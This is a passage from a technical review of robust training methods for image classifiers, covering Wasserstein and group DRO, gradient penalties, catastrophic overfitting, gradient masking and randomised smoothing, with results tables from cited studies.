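$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

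Wasserstein DRO minimises the highest average loss over all distributions Q within a distance α of the training data. To measure that distance, a plan γ pairs each starting point z with a destination z′, and d is the distance between the two points. When the order p of the Wasserstein distance is 1, α limits the average distance moved, so the adversary can leave most of the data alone and move a little of it a long way. When p = ∞, no example can move further than α, and the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training.

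*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves that for linear classifiers with p = 1 and either the hinge loss or the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the worst-case average loss equals the training loss plus α‖w‖_*. For a loss with a steeper maximum slope, the penalty grows in proportion to that slope.

Unlike the result for support vector machines, this one doesn't require the classes to overlap, because the adversary can split an example's probability and move a small part of it arbitrarily far. Suppose the two examples again have margins of 3 and 4, and α is 0.5, which gives the same total budget as before. The adversary can take 1% of the total probability from the first example and move it a distance of 50. The margin there falls to −47 and the hinge loss rises to 48, which adds 0.48 to the average. Moving less probability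 further brings the increase as close as desired to 0.5, the amount the penalty adds.

The equality therefore depends on an adversary that can turn a tiny share of the data into extreme inputs. This is impossible with photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range. The equality also assumes that the adversary cannot change labels. Gao and colleagues note that it fails when labels are uncertain too, although the problem may still reduce to one that standard convex solvers can handle.

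Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the exact result to every p and to measures of risk other than the average loss. They also showed that, even for linear rules, the equality between the worst-case average loss and a standard norm penalty holds only for the loss functions they identify.

For smooth losses that are not linear in the input, Gao and colleagues proved an approximate version. As α shrinks to zero, the worst-case loss approaches the training loss plus α times a summary of the gradient norms at the training examples, with an error that shrinks faster than α. For an adversary with p = ∞, the summary is the mean of the norms; for p = 2, it is their root mean square; and for p = 1, it is the largest norm. Penalising the mean gradient norm therefore approximates training against an adversary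 that moves every example a little.

### The error from curvature

A result that holds as α shrinks to zero gives no guarantee at the attack size a developer cares about. Such a guarantee requires a bound on the approximation error, which follows from a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Write g for ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*, the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, also measured in the dual norm. On the way from x to x + δ, after a fraction t of the journey, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most tL‖δ‖. Adding up this difference over the whole journey gives

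$$\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta\,\big|\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}L\|\delta\|^2$$

Over all changes of size at most ε, the linear term ∇ℓ(x)·δ reaches a maximum of εg. Hence

$$\Big|\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;-\;\big(\ell(x)+\varepsilon g\big)\Big|\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}L\varepsilon^2$$

If the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, g is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The one-step attack maximizes the same linear term. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proved that training on one-step attacks is equivalent to adding εg to the loss, up to terms of order ε².

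The error bound divided by the penalty is Lε/(2g). With g = 2 and L = 4, this ratio equals ε. At ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.02, or 10% of the penalty. At ε = 1, the penalty and the error bound are both 2, and the true increase in the loss could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 4. In one dimension, starting from x = 0, the loss 2x − 2x² gives an increase of 0.5, and the loss 2x + 2x² gives an increase of 4.

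Training on the penalty can make the approximation worse. It lowers g at the training examples but doesn't necessarily lower L, so the ratio Lε/(2g) may rise. In the extreme case, the loss has zero gradient at every training example and curves upwards around it. The penalty is then zero, but an attack can still raise the loss by as much as Lε²/2. An attack that relies on the gradient at the original input would have no direction to move in, which is a form of gradient masking.

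The same failure can occur without a neural network, for example in a linear classifier with logistic loss. Suppose an example has a margin of 5 and the attack can lower it by 10. The loss at the original input is 0.007 and the gradient penalty adds 0.067, so the estimated worst-case loss is 0.074. The attack actually lowers the margin to −5, where the loss is 5.01, about 68 times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the loss is nearly flat at a margin of 5 but rises steeply as the margin falls. Putting the penalty inside the loss, by subtracting 10 from the margin before computing the loss, would give the exact worst case.

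A more detailed approximation helps less than one might expect. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) adds a term for the curvature at the input. In the example above, that would raise the estimate only to 0.41, because the curvature is also close to zero where the classifier is confident. To avoid this problem, *SOAR* moves the calculation to a nearby point, reached with a random start and one attack step. This restores a little of the search that the penalty was meant to replace, and the resulting networks were still vulnerable to AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks.

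### Random noise in many dimensions

Random noise needs no gradient or formula, but in high dimensions it rarely comes near the worst case. If a linear score has d weights, all equal to w, and each coordinate changes by either +ε or −ε, an adversary can move the score by dwε by giving every change the same sign.

If the signs s₁, …, s_d are chosen at random, the score moves by wε times their sum. Squaring the sum produces d terms of the form s_i², each equal to 1, and many cross terms s_i s_j, which average to zero because the signs are independent. The mean square of the sum is therefore d, so the score typically moves by √d·wε. The adversary moves it by d·wε, which is √d times as much. With 10,000 weights, random signs move the score about 1/100 as far as the worst signs.

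Taking the worst of many random draws barely helps. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the random sum over d weights exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2d). With 10,000 weights, a tenth of the adversary's effect is t = 1,000, and the chance of exceeding it is at most e^(−50), or about 2 in 10²². Even a trillion draws would almost certainly all fall short. Stronger noise is also impractical. If the adversary may change each pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, noise would have to change each pixel by 800 to have the same typical effect.

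The gap is smaller when a few weights dominate. It equals ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all are equal in size. For w = (3, −1, 2), it is about 1.6. But if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the gap between the worst direction and a random one is √d for any weights.

The gap is even wider in the loss. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the score and its target, and the model fits an example perfectly. The adversary raises the loss by ½ε²‖w‖₁², while random signs raise it by ½ε²‖w‖₂² on average. With 10,000 weights of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the adversary adds 50 and random signs add 0.005, so training on this noise imposes a penalty 10,000 times smaller than the worst-case increase.

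A tiny penalty can still be enough if shrinking the weights doesn't reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe a linear model whose data vary along only one coordinate. Gradient descent never changes the weights on the other coordinates, so they keep their random starting values. The model makes no errors on the data, but an attack on the unused coordinates causes a loss that grows with the square of their number. Adding noise to every coordinate would eventually shrink the unused weights to zero, because the model doesn't need them to be accurate. But if a weight makes the model both more accurate and more vulnerable, a penalty 10,000 times too small will hardly affect it.

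Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, constructed a continuous range of options between noise and the worst case. Their adversary chooses a distribution of changes within a radius ρ and pays a charge, weighted by η, for departing from uniform noise. In one version, the inner maximum becomes

$$\eta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{\,\ell(x+\delta)/\eta}\big]$$

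where δ is uniform noise within the radius. A large η gives roughly the average loss under noise, and a small η gives roughly the maximum. Wang and colleagues proved that, as ρ and η both shrink, the method acts like a gradient-norm penalty if ρ is much larger than η. If ρ is much smaller, it acts like a penalty on how much the loss varies under random changes. A developer can estimate the formula from random draws, but with a small η the result depends mostly on the most harmful changes, which random draws in high dimensions almost never include.

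### When the adversary chooses a group

Some failures affect a whole category of examples. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can score well on average by recognising the background, and then fail on waterbirds photographed on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Group DRO trains against an adversary that chooses which group to emphasise:

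$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, and the weights q_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. The sum is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the adversary only has to compare the m group losses. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm in which a group's weight grows exponentially with its loss, and the model then takes a gradient step with each example weighted by group. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

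Fixed weights are the obvious static substitute. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the min-max solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Those weights need not be equal. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its losses on two groups are θ² and 4(θ − 1)². The min-max solution is θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same solution. Equal weights give θ = 0.8 and a worst-group loss of 0.64. A developer generally has to solve the min-max problem first to find the right weights.

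For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points where the best parameter setting has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a setting with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

In the experiments, group DRO itself did little until the networks no longer fit the training data perfectly. With standard settings on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so the adversary had no high-loss group to emphasise. With a much stronger penalty on the network's weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

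They then compared group DRO with sampling every group equally often. When benefit is measured by worst-group error instead of attack success rate, equal sampling recovered 0.88 of group DRO's benefit on Waterbirds and 0.86 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the share was −0.14. Equal sampling's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

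*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a broad search over training settings and a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, and reweighting changes how often training draws each example.

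| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling recovers 0.76 of group DRO's benefit on average, but no single dataset is close to that average. On MultiNLI, it recovers 0.13. On the other three datasets together, it does slightly better than group DRO, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

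In MultiNLI, the misleading clue is a negation word such as "never", which often signals a contradiction. Most of the sentence pairs contain no such word, so Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild problem. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 examples, and cutting the others to that size discards about 96% of the data. Group DRO can change how much weight each group gets without discarding any data.

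Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through its data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Ordinary training also took 39, so the saving came from the smaller dataset and not from removing the adversary.

Later work supports the view that group balance accounts for most of the benefit, but also shows that equal balance isn't always best. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that needs less computation, which trains a network normally and then refits only its last layer on held-out data. When the ratio of minority to majority examples was varied, the method generally improved on ordinary training only if the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut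 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than refitting the last layer on balanced groups, but needed more computation.

Both approaches protect only the groups that the developer defines. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) divided the same data into groups in various ways, and some divisions lowered worst-group accuracy under both group DRO and resampling. A group's makeup can also change between training and testing. When the mix of bird species in the Waterbirds minority group shifted in this way, most of the methods tested in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lost considerable worst-group accuracy.

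Group labels are expensive, and many datasets have none. Class reweighting needs only the ordinary labels, and in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments it recovered 39% of group DRO's average benefit. Hill and colleagues explain that it can help because balancing the classes often partly balances the groups within them. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. Its results are inconsistent. Idrissi and colleagues found that it averaged only 0.6 points above ordinary training. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) collects more favourable figures, in which it trails group DRO by 0.7 to 7.8 points, depending on the dataset.

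All of these methods still used group labels in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy for these choices instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. Group DRO, the adversarial method, lost its advantage and fell to 65.6%, behind group subsampling, which fell the least, to 68.4%.

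Some methods replace the missing group labels with guesses. GEORGE, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses as a baseline, clusters the internal features of an ordinarily trained network and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It also chooses its final model by accuracy on the worst cluster, so it needs no true group labels at any stage. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) starts with group labels for between 3% and 15% of the validation data. It uses some of these labelled examples to train a model that predicts the missing group labels, and the rest to choose settings. This method beat earlier ones that use few or no group labels.

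## Image classifiers: one-step attacks, gradient penalties and noise

A penalty can equal the worst case exactly for a linear classifier, but it only approximates the worst case for a deep network, so its accuracy has to be measured in experiments. Image classifiers are convenient for this because the adversary's options are simple. It may change every pixel value by at most ε. Most of the experiments below use ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

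The results are robust accuracies, the percentage of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. An ordinarily trained network scores about 0 at these sizes, so the share of benefit recovered is the substitute's robust accuracy divided by that of full adversarial training.

### Multi-step and one-step training

Multi-step adversarial training uses the projected gradient descent search of Mądry and colleagues, which takes k small steps from a random starting point before each update of the network. If α is the size of a step and Π stands for bringing pixel values back within the limits, each attack step is

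$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), jumps straight to x + ε sign(∇L).

A gradient-based search usually gets close to the best result it can find within a few steps. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But some of the harmful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have led away from them.

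Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps and tested each version against strong attacks. Robust accuracy was 0% with one or two steps, 45.91% with four and 46.14% with sixteen, so almost all the benefit in this set-up came from increasing the number of steps from two to four.

### Catastrophic overfitting

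One-step training often goes well at first and then fails abruptly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a network during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the data), its accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. At the same time, its accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about as high as on unaltered images. The failure doesn't show up in the training loss, which measures only the one-step attack and therefore improves.

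Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to local nonlinearity. FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same everywhere within ε of the image. To measure how nearly this holds, they compared the gradient at an image x with the gradient at a randomly shifted point x + η within the limits:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

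Alignment is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch when the collapse happened. Until then, the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one, and their average losses had never differed by more than 5%. Afterwards, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about where the harmful changes were.

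A network can lower its loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface so that the gradient points towards a harmless change, and the one-step objective does not favour either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

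*Fast is better than free* had proposed a simple remedy: start FGSM from a random point within the limits. It argued that random starts help by making the attacks more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing every change in ten-step training to the limits, +ε or −ε, which removes that diversity. Robust accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%.

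They found a simpler explanation, which is that the random start makes the change shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A random start followed by a step of 1.25ε, then brought back within the limits, gives a change about 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

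A random start therefore only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it worked up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. It can also fail when training runs longer. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) saw plain FGSM collapse around epoch 30 and the random-start version around epoch 180, so a 100-epoch test would not have revealed the second collapse.

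Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which the network overfits to the one-step change as if it were a trigger. This explanation would fit the high accuracy on one-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the network's weights. Researchers have also proposed many remedies. *SORA* (2026) sorts earlier ones into families that include added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training.

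### Keeping the loss close to linear

If nonlinearity makes the one-step attack fail, training can penalise that nonlinearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds λ(1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))) to the loss, where η is a random change to the input x and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs. The shares in the table are calculated with ten-step training as the full adversary.

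| Training method | Clean accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Share | Robust accuracy at 16/255 (%) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 0.95 | 28.88 | 0.87 |
| Two-step | 82.15 | 48.43 | 0.97 | 9.92 | 0.30 |
| Two-step with GradAlign | 81.16 | 47.76 | 0.95 | 29.80 | 0.90 |
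| Ten-step | 81.88 | 50.04 | 1.00 | 33.24 | 1.00 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes, but it makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating a gradient. This raises the computation from two forward-backward passes to the equivalent of about six, the same as five-step training. Two-step training takes only three and did slightly better at 8/255, so GradAlign wasn't worth the extra time there. It was worth it at 16/255, where two-step training failed in some runs.

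The two-step result also conflicts with the 0% that Qin and colleagues found. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their success at 8/255 to a better step size and learning-rate schedule. Very short searches can therefore work, but they depend on settings that matter much less with a longer search.

Qin and colleagues penalised nonlinearity directly, at the point where it is worst. Their measure is the largest gap between the true loss and the loss that the gradient predicts:

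$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

An allowed change δ to the input x can alter the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, where the first term is the size of the change predicted by a linear approximation at x, and γ is the largest absolute error of that approximation over all allowed changes. Local linearity regularisation therefore adds both terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight, and evaluates them at the δ where this error is largest. Finding that δ requires an inner search, so the method is not a static substitute, but two search steps were enough on ImageNet.

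The result was 47.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. The share of benefit recovered is 1.18, although the test covered only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack because running it would have taken days.

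The baseline was also weaker than adversarial training can be. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller network of the same family, trained with only three attack steps, with 42.2% accuracy under a standard suite of strong attacks. At 16/255, linearity regularisation lost its advantage. It needed ten steps, its robust accuracy was 6.1% against the baseline's 6.3%, and its clean accuracy was about 13 points lower.

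### Gradient masking

After catastrophic overfitting, a network looks robust to any attack that relies on one gradient, which is a case of gradient masking. Vivek and Babu (2020) observed this in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* by plotting the loss around training images. Early in FGSM training, the loss surface was smooth, and one-step and multi-step attacks raised the loss by similar amounts. Later, the surface curved sharply near each image, and one-step attacks produced much lower losses than multi-step attacks.

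Some defences mask gradients by design. A step that rounds pixel values, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a defence that transforms each image at random gives a different gradient every time. Such methods take little compute and can perform very well against an ordinary gradient attack. An attacker can get past the rounding by computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of it, and past the randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws. Xie and colleagues recount that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of supposedly robust defences in 2018, but not adversarial training.

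AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, made such failures easier to detect. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Three follow gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found many cases where the original evaluation had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude from those tests that ordinary multi-step training had the best robust accuracy among methods without extra training data, and that the higher figures reported for other such defences were overestimates.

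AutoAttack still gives a lower bound on what an attacker can do. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that was more effective against 16 of 20 defended models because it handles cases where one part of the loss overwhelms the gradient of another.

Masking varies in degree, and even multi-step training may produce a little of it. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 57.94% under a 20-step attack, compared with 56.44% for linearity regularisation. Under a much stronger attack that targeted each wrong class in turn, adversarial training fell to 49.79% and linearity regularisation to 52.81%. The share of benefit recovered rose from 0.97 to 1.06 because the weaker attack had overstated the adversarially trained network's robustness. GradAlign's robust accuracy was similarly overstated, and AutoAttack reduced it from 47.58% to 44.54% at 8/255 and from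 28.88% to 20.56% at 16/255.

A few quick checks can expose serious gradient masking. A multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack. As the allowed change grows, the loss should rise steadily and robust accuracy should eventually reach zero. Attacks built on another network should work less well than attacks built on the defended network. Masking can reverse this, because it hides the defended network's gradients but not the other network's.

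### Training on natural images alone

A gradient-norm penalty needs no attack during training, but it is an obvious candidate for masking because it shrinks the very gradient that attacks follow. For years it also gave poor results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, showed that it can work well on ImageNet. In ordinary pixel units, their objective is

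$$0.8\,\ell(x) \;+\; 1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = 4/255$$

The first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is ℓ + ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, so this objective gives the penalty one and a half times as much weight, relative to the loss, as the estimate does. Training uses only unaltered images.

They trained a base-size Swin Transformer, a modern image network, for 100 epochs, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They trained the comparison model from the same starting point against a three-step attack with ε = 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using attacks from AutoAttack.

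| Training method | Clean | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient norm | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty recovered a 0.92 share of the benefit (51.58/56.12). Each batch took 63% as long as in three-step training but about two and a half times as long as in ordinary training, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with adversarial training. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48%, a share of 0.94, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

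The share rose to 0.98 at 2/255 and 0.99 at 1/255, as expected of a linear approximation, although an adversary trained for those smaller changes might have done better. For larger changes, up to 32/255, the gap grew but stayed below 10 points.

The error bound in the previous section did not establish whether such a penalty would also reduce curvature, but here it did. The average curvature of the loss at the test images was about 1,000,000 for the ordinary network, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. A short distance away in the direction of an attack, however, the penalised network's curvature and loss both rose well above those of the adversarially trained network. The penalty is applied only at the images themselves, which probably accounts for much of the 4.5-point shortfall.

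Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also looked for gradient masking and found little sign of it. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy against attacks built on the adversarially trained network, but only 54% against the same kind of attack built on the penalised network. Its accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew.

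One-step training with a random start collapsed in this set-up. At epoch 57, the network labelled 52% of images correctly under a one-step attack but 9.78% under a 100-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse on ImageNet at the same ε, but they used an older type of network and a different training schedule.

#### Why activation functions matter

The penalty's success depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. Many older networks use ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0 and is constant everywhere else. To reduce a penalty on the gradient, the training algorithm must compute how the gradient changes with the parameters. With ReLU, much of that change happens in jumps that differentiation misses. GeLU and SiLU have nearly the same shape as ReLU but bend smoothly.

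To isolate this effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped the activation function in a ResNet-50, an older design, and trained each version both ways for 50 epochs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation function | Clean, gradient norm | Robust, gradient norm | Clean, adversarial | Robust, adversarial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 | 0.22 |
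| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 | 0.92 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 | 0.92 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU added about 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty, but only 1 point under adversarial training. With ReLU, the network could not fit clean images at this penalty strength. Networks with smooth activations like GeLU still failed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, because the gradient's size changes drastically at the start of training. These requirements may explain many of the earlier disappointing results with gradient penalties.

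On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of 39.60%, which is 0.94 of the 42.05% from adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 8 points higher. This comparison is less convincing because the adversarial training baseline was weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM with GradAlign reached 44.54% under AutoAttack with a similar network, and the penalty's accuracy is 0.89 of that.

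The direction of the gradient also matters. In a separate experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the network when the gradients of its class scores did not concentrate on the edges in each picture, without constraining their size. This penalty alone gave a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255, or 62% of the benefit of adversarial training.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise added only during training is usually much weaker than a worst-case perturbation, by a factor of up to √d for an image with d pixel values. Adding noise when the network makes its predictions can guarantee that no attack of a given size will work, which none of the methods above can do.

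Randomised smoothing takes an ordinary network and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever label the network gives most often across many noisy copies of the image. Suppose the winning label has a probability p of more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

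$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof depends on how much the distributions of noisy copies around the original and changed images overlap. Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. The winning label loses the most probability when the network's decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to the move. Even then, its probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half only at r = R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower the label's probability to 0.75 at worst, so the label would stay the same.

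The guarantee holds for any network, so gradient masking cannot invalidate it. Training needs no inner loop, because the developer only has to train the network to recognise noisy images. Most of the computation moves to prediction time, since estimating p for one image may take thousands of forward passes. Because p is estimated, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

R is a Euclidean length, but the standard image attack may change every pixel value by up to ε. If it changes all d values by the full ε, the length is ε√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so an attack with ε = 4/255 can have a length of 6.1. If a developer classifies 100,000 noisy copies and all of them get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 6.1 would take a σ of 1.6, and because pixel values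 only run from 0 to 1, noise that strong would hide the picture.

Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that noise that protects every possible base network against changes of ε per pixel must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d for at least 99% of the pixels. Certificates that exploit the structure of a particular network may still be possible. The theorem also doesn't mean that a smoothed classifier will fail under a per-pixel attack, only that this kind of proof cannot rule out such a failure.

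### What the strongest models use

The strongest image classifiers in two studies from 2026 were trained with an inner loop. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and describes them all as adversarially trained. The best model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It applies MeanSparse, which filters a network's internal features after training, to a very large adversarially trained network. The survey appeared in July 2026, but its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

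For a study that appeared in November 2026, Reznik and colleagues selected four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against a three-step attack. The strongest, a large Swin Transformer, correctly labelled 62.3% of a 1,000-image sample under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 79.7% without an attack. The network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty reached 51.58%, but it is smaller, so the difference is not all due to the inner loop.

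This protection lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, and the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

The protection also covers only small changes to each pixel. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that pairs of robust classifiers would label differently, then asked people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made for its own pairings, which is no better than chance. Individual people agreed with the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

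## Robust reinforcement learning: adversaries, entropy terms and random environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a long series of actions, and a disturbance at one step affects every later step, whereas an altered picture given to an image classifier affects only that picture's label. The agent follows a policy, which gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Developers often train robots in simulation, where a fall does no damage. But no simulator gets friction, weight and other details exactly right, so a policy that works in the simulator can fail on the real robot.

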